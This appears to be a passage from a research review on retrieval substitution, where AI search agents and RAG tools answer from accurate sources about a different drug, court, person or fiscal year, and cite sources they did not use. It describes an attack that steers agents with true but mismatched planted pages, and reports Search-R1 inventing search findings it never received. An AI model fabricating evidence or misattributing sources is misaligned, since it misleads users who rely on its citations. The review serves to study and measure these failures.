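The same kind of clue can also help. With the planted pages, Gemini's accuracy on BrowseComp+ rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, and the confidence interval for the gain excludes zero. One question asked for the protagonist of a video game that a certain company had adapted for an early console. Without the planted pages, Gemini named the wrong character. A planted page gave the game's title, *Venture*, as the answer to a neighbouring question, and Gemini used it to work out that the protagonist is Winky. An agent that ignored every document about a neighbouring question would therefore lose some correct answers.

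Zhang and colleagues also varied the timing and format of the planted pages, using Tongyi as the agent. The agent adopted the planted answer in 9 of 100 runs when the page appeared early in the search, 10 when it appeared in the middle, and 15 when it appeared near the end. It adopted the answer 23% of the time when the page had a labelled answer field and 19% when the page made the same claim in ordinary prose. Both effects are small for samples of this size, and accuracy hardly changed in the format test.

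Using several rewrites of the question made more difference. Adoption was 20.2% and accuracy 49.5% with ten records from a single rewrite, compared with 15.0% and 73.0% with ten records from several rewrites. Perhaps ten pages that agree look like confirmation, while different answers make it more obvious that the pages are about different things. But on questions the agent had already got wrong, the varied records did not reduce adoption, which was 28.6%, compared with 22.2% for the single rewrite.

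### Distracting passages

Models accept passages about a slightly different question even when they don't run the search themselves. In *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024), Park and Lee gave models the top five Wikipedia passages for each question. For a question about who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, one passage was about a teenager who had won first prize in another competition in 2012. The model named the teenager instead of Wilhelm Röntgen. On one set of questions, GPT-4o mini gave a wrong answer 53.9% of the time when none of the five passages contained the answer, despite instructions to reply "unanswerable".

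Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, devised a measure of how strongly an irrelevant passage p tempts a model to answer a question q. They told the model to answer from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is

DE(q, p) = 1 − Pr(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

A score near 0 means the model almost always declines, and a score near 1 means it almost always answers. Different models tended to give high scores to the same passages.

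Irrelevant passages that ranked higher in the search results were more distracting, and adding a reranker made the top few even more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues reason that an irrelevant passage ranks high because the retriever and reranker score it as relevant, so the language model is likely to treat it as relevant too. If the intended source is missing, a better reranker may therefore select a more convincing substitute.

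A distracting passage also lowers accuracy when the correct passage is present. Across seven models, adding a passage with a score above 0.8 lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. Adding a passage with a score below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports that accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 35.09% to 24.56% after a change to one document in a set that had contained the answer.

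However, closeness to the question doesn't always make a passage distracting. Amiraz and colleagues had a language model write four kinds of irrelevant passage. The least distracting kind was the one most like an adjacent document. It covered a closely related topic, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's eldest son for a question about when Lincoln was born. The most distracting kind gave a wrong answer while hedging about whether it was true. So the models could often reject a passage about a different person, at least when the passage named that person clearly.

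*TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari et al., 2026) found a larger effect for true statements about the wrong thing. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, in English and Farsi, each with a true but irrelevant hint. One question asks which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. She was Swiss, but the hint describes his marriage to his second wife, a German student, and most of the models answered "Germany". The hints lowered the accuracy of nine models by 25% on average, and some models chose the option that matched the hint up to 77% of the time. Models did worst when the hint shared people, institutions or dates with the correct explanation but differed in the detail that settled the question.

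The test made this error easy to make. The prompt introduced the hint as "a piece of information", one of the wrong options often matched it, and the model had to pick an option. The 25% is better evidence that this kind of hint misleads models than of how often it does so in ordinary use.

The model's own knowledge of the answer also matters. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) compares easy questions with hard ones, for which the models' own knowledge is weak. With distracting documents, the models gave wrong answers to 15.8% of the easy questions and 72.4% of the hard ones. With random documents, they gave wrong answers to 6.8% and 65.4%. Compared with random documents, distracting ones therefore added 9 percentage points to the error rate on easy questions and 7 on hard ones. Most of the errors on hard questions happened because the models answered when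 they had neither the knowledge nor the evidence.

### Questions with a false premise

Sometimes no intended source exists because the question is mistaken. Someone might ask which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's freestyle 125 kg class at the 2016 Olympics. No Iranian did, but Hassan Yazdani won gold at 74 kg. A search is likely to find reports about Yazdani, and a model that answers "Hassan Yazdani" has used a true report about the wrong weight class and confirmed the user's mistake.

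*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 889 questions that have no proper answer. Each question is a chain of two to five steps, one of which fails because it contains a false premise, asks for something nobody knows, or leaves out necessary context. A model passed if it identified the problem by declining, asking for clarification or correcting the question. The best model passed 42.9% of the time when it could search.

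Search often made the models worse. Depending on the model, they failed 20.4% to 67.3% of the questions they had handled correctly without search, and correctly handled only 4.2% to 16.9% of those they had failed. The failures with search include both false answers and cases where an agent used up its eight searches without replying. Qwen3.6-27B, which lost the largest share of its correct refusals, ran out of searches on 54.8% of all questions. GPT-5.4 almost never ran out, but it answered 72.7% of the questions as if nothing were wrong with them, compared with 68.8% without search. Xie and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning and did not tell them they could decline, so other settings might give better results.

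All ten models did best on false premises, passing between 17.1% and 59.0% of the time, and worst on questions with missing context, at 1.2% to 11.6%. Xie and colleagues point out that a search can find a document that contradicts a false premise. If the user has left out a necessary detail, there is no such document to find, and the search results offer plausible ways to fill the gap. A model that picks one and answers without mentioning the choice comes very close to retrieval substitution.

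In some runs, the model retrieved documents that showed what was wrong with the question. In 15.8% to 42.4% of those runs, depending on the model, it kept searching and gave an answer that ignored the problem.

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more mixed picture of search. Its 254 questions were designed to bring up conflicting or unhelpful search results, and more than half depend on telling similar entities or events apart. Adding search results halved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, from 22.4% to 11.0%, but search raised GPT-5's from 37.8% to 63.8%. GPT-5 was tested after the questions were public, which may have raised its scores. Only 11 of the questions had false premises. The four models tested without search got none of these right, while the five tested with search each got between zero and three. Eleven questions are too few to weigh against Xie and colleagues' results,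 but they show that search can expose a false premise as well as reinforce one.

### Resemblance, pressure to answer, and lost conditions

One explanation is that the model matches the passage to the question by overall similarity and gives too little weight to the condition on which they differ. The *TruthTrap* results fit this explanation well. Models seem to do something similar when they have no documents. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate Testing Reasoning Against Priors* (Hu, Tong and colleagues) describes models that follow a familiar association even when a condition in the question rules it out.

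Models may also answer without suitable evidence because training rewards answers. An experiment in *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) helps to separate this explanation from resemblance. They deleted the articles containing the answers to 557 questions from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The search tool still returned its usual number of passages, none of which contained the answer. Seven agents gave wrong answers to a large share of the questions, and 65% of those wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage.

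The researchers then replaced the passages with a message saying that the search had found no reliable results. On one of the two question sets, Qwen3-8B replied "unknown" 15.2% of the time with the passages and 90.7% of the time with the message, and its wrong answers fell from 79.0% to 7.4%. When the researchers instead kept the passages and put a warning above them, the model replied "unknown" only 20.6% of the time. So for this model, the passages caused most of the errors.

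By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, replied "unknown" only 0.4% of the time with the passages and 2.7% with the message. Its wrong answers fell only from 52.9% with the passages to 46.3% with the message. When given the message, it answered from memory and was right about as often as it was wrong. The irrelevant passages seem to account for a small part of Opus's errors, and its readiness to answer for much more. The scoring used string matching, which can mark a correct answer as wrong, so the true error rates are probably lower.

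Search-R1, a model trained to use a search engine, gives the clearest sign that training pushes a model to answer. Its training rewarded only answers that matched the correct one and gave nothing for "unknown". The model declined to answer less than 1% of the time, even after the message. In 72% of the wrong answers that followed, it described in its written reasoning a finding the search had never returned.

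The way users ask can add to the pressure. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) gave models without search about 13,000 claims, in wordings that ranged from neutral to insistent. The models agreed with a claim more often when the wording assumed it more strongly. Models that reasoned before answering were 2 to 11 points more accurate but still left 26% to 42% of false claims unchallenged. Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect that models treat agreement as what the user wants, and that training to produce a single final answer makes this worse. They did not test either idea separately.

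The third possibility is that search agents lose one of the original conditions as they write new queries and read more pages. Tongyi's detour through molecular weight and the higher adoption of pages that appeared late both seem to fit this explanation. In a related result from Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.4 caught 38.5% of problems in the last step of a chain, but only 16.7% in the first step and 7.8% in the middle. They suggest that later steps draw attention away from an earlier flaw. In the lazy grounding study, telling GPT-5 mini to keep the original conditions fixed reduced adoption but didn't eliminate it.

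These results have other explanations, however. A page seen late is also the most recent text in the model's input, and it arrives when the agent is about to answer. Forgetting also can't be necessary for the error, since the *TruthTrap* models had the question and the hint together in one short prompt. Resemblance and pressure to answer have better support, and they probably combine, with the model answering regardless and taking its answer from the adjacent document.

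### Steering answers with true pages

If agents accept accurate pages that answer a slightly different question, someone could influence their answers without publishing anything false. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a company could write product pages that closely match shoppers' requests, even though the products fail one requirement. For example, if a shopper asks for a waterproof jacket under $100, an agent could recommend a $140 jacket from a page that describes it accurately. An AI developer could also publish correct answers to questions that closely resemble public benchmark questions, so that competing agents would use those answers and score lower. Zhang and colleagues don't report that anyone has carried out either attack.

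Defences against misinformation would miss such pages because, like the empagliflozin trial, they would pass a fact-check. A filter for unreliable sources may not flag a manufacturer's accurate page about its own product. Filters for prompt injection look for hidden commands to the model, and these pages contain none.

The fault can be found only by comparing the page with the user's question. A search engine can't make that comparison when it indexes the page, because nobody has asked the question yet. Removing the jacket page from the index would harm other searches, since it may be exactly right for a shopper with a budget of $150.

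The model's doubts about a page may not help much either. When Shafiei and colleagues asked models whether the English hints, taken alone, were true, the models called only 45.1% of them true and were uncertain about 42.3%. Many of the same models still followed the hints when answering the questions.

An attacker would have to predict what people will ask. That is easy for public benchmarks and probably for common shopping queries, but much harder for detailed personal questions. The attacker's pages would also have to rank well in a real search engine, which the lazy grounding study did not test.

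## What happens when the source is about another drug, person or jurisdiction?

Retrieval substitution also happens when nobody has planted a misleading page. Drugs belong to classes, courts in different places decide similar cases, and people share surnames, so a search for one can easily return accurate documents about another. The best measurements of how often models then confuse the two come from medicine. In law, the main evidence is an audit of commercial research tools, and for people it is mostly news reports and lawsuits.

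### One drug's evidence presented as another's

Caruzzo and colleagues measured deceptive grounding, their term for presenting one drug's clinical evidence as another's, in a benchmark designed to provoke the error and in a RAG system already in use. The benchmark has a factorial design, which varies several conditions in combination to separate their effects. Under the most adversarial conditions, rates of deceptive grounding across 13 models ranged from 8% to 87%. Because those conditions were chosen to favour the error, the rates are not estimates of how often a patient or doctor would meet it. However, a model can receive the wrong drug's evidence without misusing it, since at least one model made the error only 8% of the time under these conditions.

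Models fine-tuned on medical or biomedical material had failure rates of up to 86.7%, at the top of the range, and Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that specialization makes the failure worse. This may be because the training makes a model better at writing up clinical evidence without teaching it to check which drug the evidence concerns.

To find the cause, the researchers ran an ablation, removing the clinical evidence about specific drugs from the retrieved documents. Deceptive grounding disappeared, and all the remaining failures were confabulations, in which the model made up its evidence. In the ertugliflozin example, the chatbot would get pages that describe empagliflozin but contain no trial results. Without the 38% figure to copy, it would have to invent any figure it gave.

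Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that the same trigger leads to both misattribution and invention. Consistent with this, Search-R1 often made up findings when its search returned nothing. Filtering out documents about other drugs would therefore stop the misattribution, but the user might get an invented figure instead unless the model also learned to decline. That could still be an improvement, since faithfulness checks are designed to find claims with no source behind them. The filter might also reduce the total number of errors. In the ablation, every remaining failure was an invention, but there may have been fewer failures than before.

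In the deployed system, deceptive grounding occurred in about 58 of 740 drug-disease pairs (7.8%). The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, likely because a new drug has few documents of its own while older drugs in its class have many. The model may also have seen little about the new drug in training.

The 7.8% is the better guide to ordinary use, but it comes from a single deployed system, and a different mix of drugs or a different search index could change it a lot. The lowest benchmark rate is similar, at 8%, but it comes from the most resistant model under the hardest conditions. Caruzzo and colleagues also built a check on whether the evidence concerns the drug in the question, which caught nearly all of these errors.

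### Does the model's own knowledge protect it?

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave models trial reports that no doctor would believe, to test how much the models still relied on what they had learned in training. A model that has read about ertugliflozin, for example, might be expected to doubt a claim that the drug cuts cardiovascular deaths by 38%.

They began with 203 questions drawn from Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of medical trials. Each question asks whether some outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment as with another, and comes with the trial reports needed to answer it, about two on average. GPT-5 mini then replaced the treatment everywhere in the question and the reports, and left the rest of the text alone. The replacements were of four kinds:

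- a made-up word, such as "blirbex"
- a real medical treatment, such as penicillin, usually one for a different condition
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

This produced 809 altered questions. Nine models answered them with "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain", and also in their own words. Mo and colleagues recorded how often each model was uncertain and how often it gave the answer that was correct for the original treatment, which they call evidence adherence. High adherence on the heroin questions means the model treated the altered reports as real trials of heroin.

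Without the trial reports, the models were uncertain more often, so they had some relevant knowledge. With the reports, they answered questions about bowling balls and poisons much as they had answered those about the real treatments. Telling them to be experienced clinicians made no difference. Telling them to be sceptical helped a little, but every model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was still less than 13 percentage points above its rate for the real treatments. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones at flagging the strange treatments. Medical fine-tuning did not make HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, the only medical model tested, more sensitive to them either. That agrees with what Caruzzo and colleagues found, although one small model is weak evidence.

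The models' written reasoning shows how they accommodated the evidence. One wrote that "SIM card" might refer to a flat, possibly absorbable material. Another planned to compare the results of "the ladder arm" with those of standard care. Some models objected, including one that wrote that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment and questioned the article's reliability. But once the models had the reports, up to 80% of outputs about toxic substances showed no sign of hesitation.

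Mo and colleagues also examined how one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, internally represented a toaster as it processed trial reports about one. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish everyday objects from medical treatments using the model's representations of the words. After about six mentions of the toaster, the classifier consistently labelled it as a treatment. This didn't happen when the researchers scattered the word "toaster" through unrelated sentences from medical trials, so medical vocabulary alone didn't cause the change. The case study covers only one word in one model, but it suggests that the accumulating evidence replaced the model's ordinary representation of a toaster.

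The experiment does not measure retrieval substitution, because Mo and colleagues changed the question and the evidence together, so the treatment named in the source always matched the one in the question. High adherence to the source isn't always a fault. "Blirbex" could be a new drug, and a model that knows nothing about it should probably rely on the trials. The multiple-choice instructions also reserved "uncertain" for weak, imprecise or missing evidence, rather than for implausible treatments such as bowling balls. The models behaved similarly when they could write freely, so the answer format can't fully explain the results.

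The results suggest that a model's background knowledge is a poor safeguard once a formal trial report is in its prompt. Mo and colleagues tried to strengthen it in two small models by having another model flag implausible evidence and by asking for an answer from memory first. Both changes made the models better at detecting the problem, but they still tended to follow the evidence. The strongest models in the main experiment were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and the leading models of late 2026 may be less likely to follow such evidence.

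*MedFabric* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a model can do worse with a wrong passage than with none. It contains 646 medical statements made false by small changes in wording, each paired with a nearly identical true one. A strong language model scored 91% at detecting the false statements when it had the right passage and 35% when it had a wrong one. It scored higher than 35% with no passage, so the wrong passage stopped it from using information it already had.

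### Legal authority that does not apply

In law, the right answer depends on the place and the date as well as the topic. A court decision can stop being good law when a higher court overrules it, even though its text doesn't change. *Hallucination-Free?* therefore defines an answer as misgrounded if the tool retrieves and cites documents from the wrong jurisdiction, even if it reports them accurately. Computer scientists would often call the same answer grounded, because it follows the retrieved text.

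The study appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2025. The researchers put 202 queries to three commercial tools between March and May 2024. Seventy of the queries concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law. One was whether employers in the Sixth Circuit, a region of the US federal appeals courts, must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. The researchers graded the answers by hand, and an additional grader agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of a sample of 48.

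Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one in six queries, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on a third. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers to 62% of the queries, mostly because it searches a much smaller collection. Hallucinations therefore made up more than 40% of its complete answers.

These figures don't measure how often the tools relied on inapplicable authority. The study counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains any false statement or if a citation doesn't support its claim, and many of the published examples are misreadings of the right case. Westlaw's tool, for instance, sometimes reported the opposite of what a court had decided. The "misgrounded" label also covers only answers that are otherwise correct. If a tool answered a question about Texas with Ohio's rule, the answer would usually be wrong, and the study would grade it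 as incorrect rather than misgrounded. Hallucination rates were slightly higher on queries about jurisdictions and changes in the law, but they were also high on general legal questions, so using law from the wrong place or time explains only part of the problem.

In an answer about abortion law, Lexis+ AI cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision. But the passage it relied on in *Reynolds* described an earlier case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Lexis displayed a positive symbol beside *Reynolds* because no court had overturned that decision. A lawyer who checked only whether the cited case existed and was still good law would have accepted the answer.

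In another case, Lexis+ AI described the clean hands doctrine but called it the equity clean-up doctrine, and cited a real appeals court decision. The clean hands doctrine denies help to someone who has acted in bad faith. The equity clean-up doctrine lets a court that is already hearing one kind of claim decide related legal issues as well.

Westlaw's tool confused two stages of a single case. It reported that the Ninth Circuit had treated a programme using the interest on clients' pooled funds as an automatic "taking" of property under the Constitution. A panel of the court had said so, but a larger group of its judges later overruled the panel. Both decisions came from the same court and involved the same parties, so checking the jurisdiction and the parties would not have caught the error.

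The researchers also tested a false premise by asking Lexis+ AI, a product sold to lawyers, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure decision by a different judge. The researchers suspect the search matched the word "judge", which occurs nine times in the short document, and the surname of the plaintiff, William Luther.

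The tools have changed since the tests, and the rates are now more than two years old. LexisNexis released a second generation of its product before the June 2024 version of the preprint. The rates are best read as evidence that access to a professional legal database did not prevent these errors in 2024.

### People with the same surname

In December 2025, a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because of a Google AI Overview, the summary that can appear above search results. The overview falsely described him as convicted of offences including sexual assault and internet luring, according to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025). MacIsaac learned of the error only when the First Nation confronted him.

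MacIsaac has said that the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name, CKOM reported. Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler* adds that the other man is from Newfoundland. If this is right, the case is a clear example of retrieval substitution. The articles may have been accurate about their subject. A shared surname and region seem to have been enough to cause the error, whereas the trombonist and the president called Abe Lincoln shared a full name.

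The First Nation, Sipekne'katik, later apologized publicly, and Google amended the search result, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1316*. Google Canada said in December that when its summaries misinterpret online content, it uses the mistakes to improve the system. In February 2026, MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in Ontario, arguing among other things that the defective design of AI Overviews had caused the harm. He discontinued the suit on July 29, according to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026). The case ended without a ruling on how the summary came about, so the explanation still rests on MacIsaac's account and the press reports.

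A lawsuit in Illinois may involve a similar mix-up. James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that AI Overviews repeatedly described him as a prisoner serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) covers the amended complaint, which he filed on October 14, 2026. One alleged summary attributed the claim to Wikipedia, but the complaint says the Wikipedia article did not contain it. Another said he was imprisoned in Butner, North Carolina.

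Keene's allegations are unproven, and it isn't clear that the case involves substitution. The details could have come from accurate pages about a real prisoner, perhaps one connected with Keene's story, which the television series *Black Bird* dramatized. A model could also have invented them. Either way, the supposed Wikipedia source would be a bad citation. A judge allowed part of the suit to proceed in September, so the court may eventually have to examine where the statements came from.

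These incidents show that the error can do serious harm, but not how common it is, because nobody has counted the searches for people's names that produced correct summaries. Other cases probably go unreported, because the person in the summary is usually not the one who searched, and a venue that chooses another musician has no reason to explain why.

### The wrong company or year

For companies, the clearest figures are for non-disclosure agreements. They cover only the search step, so they don't show how often a model would present one company's terms as another's.

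An accurate filing can produce a wrong answer when a company's financial year differs from the calendar year. Nvidia's revenue was $60.9 billion in fiscal 2024, which ended in January 2024, and $130.5 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025. Someone who asks how much Nvidia took in during 2024 probably means the calendar year, nearly all of which falls in fiscal 2025. A system that matches "2024" to "fiscal 2024" would report less than half of the right amount and cite a genuine filing that contains the figure. A subject check would have to compare the dates the filing covers with the period the user means, because the filing's label appears to match the question.

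Companies have also gone to court over AI summaries. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports on a German decision that AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The summaries could have used warnings about other firms, but they could also have misread pages about the right ones, so the ruling is weaker evidence of substitution than the MacIsaac case.

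### When evidence about a related subject is useful

Banning evidence about related subjects altogether would be a mistake. Doctors often reason from one drug to another when the drugs work in the same way. A benefit or harm that the whole group shares is called a class effect. Whether this reasoning is justified depends on which outcome is being measured, as trials of ertugliflozin and three related drugs show. The table gives the change in the rate of each outcome compared with placebo in people with type 2 diabetes.

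| Drug | Hospitalization for heart failure | Cardiovascular death |
|---|---|---|
| Empagliflozin | 35% lower | 38% lower |
| Canagliflozin | 33% lower | 13% lower |
| Dapagliflozin | 27% lower | 2% lower |
| Ertugliflozin | 30% lower | 8% lower |

The results for heart failure are similar, and each is statistically significant, so we could reasonably expect a similar benefit from a fifth drug of this class that had no trial of its own. The reductions in cardiovascular death range from 2% to 38%, and only empagliflozin's is statistically significant. The trials enrolled different kinds of patients, so the drugs themselves may differ less than the figures in the table. But we still couldn't confidently use empagliflozin's figure to predict another drug's effect on deaths.

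An inference from one drug to another is stronger when the drugs share a mechanism, several of them have had consistent results on the same outcome, and the trial patients are similar to the person asking. It also matters whether direct evidence exists. Ertugliflozin has its own trial, so an answer about ertugliflozin should lead with that result, regardless of the results for other drugs.

For the hypothetical fifth drug, an honest answer would be that no trial has tested its effect on heart failure, that four related drugs lowered hospitalizations by 27% to 35%, and that a similar benefit is likely but unproven. For deaths, it would be that the related drugs gave different results and the question is open. Such answers are probably most useful for recently approved drugs, which often have little evidence of their own and for which Caruzzo and colleagues found the higher rate of misattribution.

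Naming the other drug does not always keep an answer from misleading. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that medical answers can mislead patients even when they are literally accurate and come from the source documents. For example, a chatbot could correctly write that drugs of ertugliflozin's type have reduced cardiovascular deaths by up to 38%, but a patient taking ertugliflozin would be misled if the chatbot left out that drug's own trial.

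When the courts of one state have not decided a question, a lawyer there may cite a decision from another state as persuasive authority, which a judge may follow but doesn't have to. A legal research tool can do the same if it identifies where the decision comes from and makes clear that it isn't binding. Even then, it can cite an overruled decision only as history.

A source about one person usually supports no inference about another. A man's convictions are not evidence about a fiddler who shares his surname, so the AI Overview should have left them out.

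## How does the model connect the wrong source to the question afterwards?

A model can end up citing the wrong source in two ways. It may write the answer from what it learned in training and then attach a passage that looks suitable. Or it may take information from an adjacent document and word it as if it answered the user's question.

In the ertugliflozin example, a chatbot working from memory might correctly write that cardiovascular deaths were 8% lower in the drug's own trial, then link to the empagliflozin trial because it was the closest match in the search results. A chatbot working from the empagliflozin report would write 38%. Only the 38% answer is retrieval substitution in the strict sense, because the 8% answer didn't come from the linked document. In both cases the user sees a figure for ertugliflozin beside a link to a trial of another drug. The difference matters most for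 fixing the problem, because a better link would correct the 8% answer but not the 38% answer, which needs a different source.

### Answers from memory

Editing the passages can show where an answer came from. If someone changed 38% to 47% in the empagliflozin report and asked again, a chatbot that copies the report would write 47%, while one that relies on memory would repeat its old figure. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) made such edits to dates and other numbers in the passages they gave to six small open models. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable claims kept the original value, presumably because they came from memory.

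The four larger models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages. For example, one model dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977 and cited three passages, although the edited passages gave the year as 1952. How often models answer from memory depends on how implausible the edit is. For one model, 8.2% of claims came from memory when the false dates were decades off, compared with 4.6% when they were off by two to five years. Rejecting an absurd date is arguably good behavior, but the model still shouldn't cite a passage that contradicts its answer.

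Some systems post-rationalize by design. They write the whole answer first and then search for supporting documents, so the citations can't reflect where the answer came from. In other systems, the model writes the citations along with the answer, but it may not have used the documents it cites.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues devised a test for systems of this kind. They reasoned that if a model cites a document because it used it, adding irrelevant material elsewhere shouldn't change the citation, as long as the answer stays the same. The test has four steps:

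1. The model answers a question from several retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The experimenter copies a few words from a cited claim and adds them to a passage that the model did not cite for that claim.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in place.
4. The experimenter checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same claim.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. It had also been given the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which mentions the Joker but not Ledger or the film. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of that summary. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger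 passage was still available.

Wallat and colleagues ran the original test in 2024 on Command R+, a commercial model with 104 billion parameters that its developer had trained to cite sources in its answers. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. When the researchers planted the words in a random document, the model cited it 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had marked as relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

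The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That overinterprets the result, because 57% is how often the model cited a document altered to include a phrase from its own answer, and ordinary search results don't contain such copied phrases. The percentages also exclude tests in which the model didn't repeat the copied words. For random documents, the 12% is 116 of the 936 tests that remained out of 1,344. Command R+ can also cite several documents for the same few words, so in some cases it may have added the altered document to its original citation without dropping the right one.

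### A control with nothing planted

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 with stricter rules. Every sentence had to end with exactly one citation, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original. They always planted the four consecutive words of the claim with the most characters. They also added a control, because a model might have cited the altered passage anyway. Their measure subtracts those cases:

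attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | nothing planted)

For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the control rate is always zero. Removing the four words restores the original input, and Khan and Bhuyan had the model always choose the most likely next token, so it reproduces its original answer, which didn't cite the passage. The raw rate therefore needs no correction. On the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia and RAGTruth uses other web text. The rates vary so much that a rate from one dataset doesn't describe a model well.

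The control made a big difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. When any citation of the altered passage counted, wherever it appeared in the answer, the control rate was 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan had picked passages that the answer already cited. The raw rates of 79% to 90% look like severe post-rationalization on their own, but subtracting the control rate gives an effect of −10 to −21 percentage points. When only citations attached to the right claim counted, the attributable rate was 10.6% to 19.7%, and only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues got their 55% from the same kind of placement without a control, although they set out to count only citations for the copied words, which should avoid most of the problem.

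In a third version, Khan and Bhuyan replaced an uncited passage with one retrieved for a different question and planted the words there. Without the planted words, the models cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases. With them, the base model's attributable rate was 10.8%, 4.4%, 7.6% and 2.1% on the four datasets, all lower than for a passage retrieved for the question itself. Wallat and colleagues found the same pattern more strongly, with 12% for random documents and 57% for relevant ones. So copied words seem more likely to attract a citation when the passage is on a related topic, as an adjacent document always is.

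### Does rewarding correct answers improve citations?

Developers increasingly train search agents by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the final answer with a reference answer and rewards a match. This training might teach an agent to rely on its sources, and its citations might improve as a side effect. Khan and Bhuyan tested this on three open agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the attributable rate for words planted in a retrieved but uncited passage.

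| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the base model on any dataset. R-Search was slightly worse on all four, but only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, so a big improvement is unlikely, though a small one could have gone unnoticed.

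This result makes sense because an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward, so training gives it no incentive to change how it cites. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to training and penalizing the agent whenever its citation follows the planted words, but they haven't tried this.

However, the agents had learned to run their own searches over several steps, and this test gave them five fixed passages and one chance to answer. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions, but it declined less than 1% of the time when Chandradevan and colleagues let it search. Khan and Bhuyan suspect that the agents decline when they would normally search again. The rates therefore cover only the questions that each agent answered in this format, and its citations could be better or worse in a real search.

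### What does a moved citation prove?

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia-based datasets, though the figure is closer to one in eleven on QAMPARI. This conclusion depends on using the model's second answer to infer where its first came from. Because the model cited the cartoon after the planting, its original citation of the Ledger passage supposedly didn't reflect the answer's real source.

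I don't think that follows, would be the natural reply from anyone who has skimmed a stack of papers for a half-remembered source.

 Such a person can learn a fact from one paper and later credit another that contains the same phrase.

A model could similarly take the answer from the Ledger passage and then cite whichever passage best matched its sentence. The original citation would be faithful, because the Ledger passage supports the claim and the model used it. But word-matching could still move the citation to the cartoon summary once that summary contained four of the words. A moved citation is therefore good evidence that the model chooses citations superficially, but much weaker evidence that it answered from memory.

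A citation that doesn't move is also ambiguous. A model that learned about Ledger in training might keep citing the Ledger passage because it was still the best match. The share of citations that move is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share that are unfaithful, since faithful citations can move and unfaithful ones can stay.

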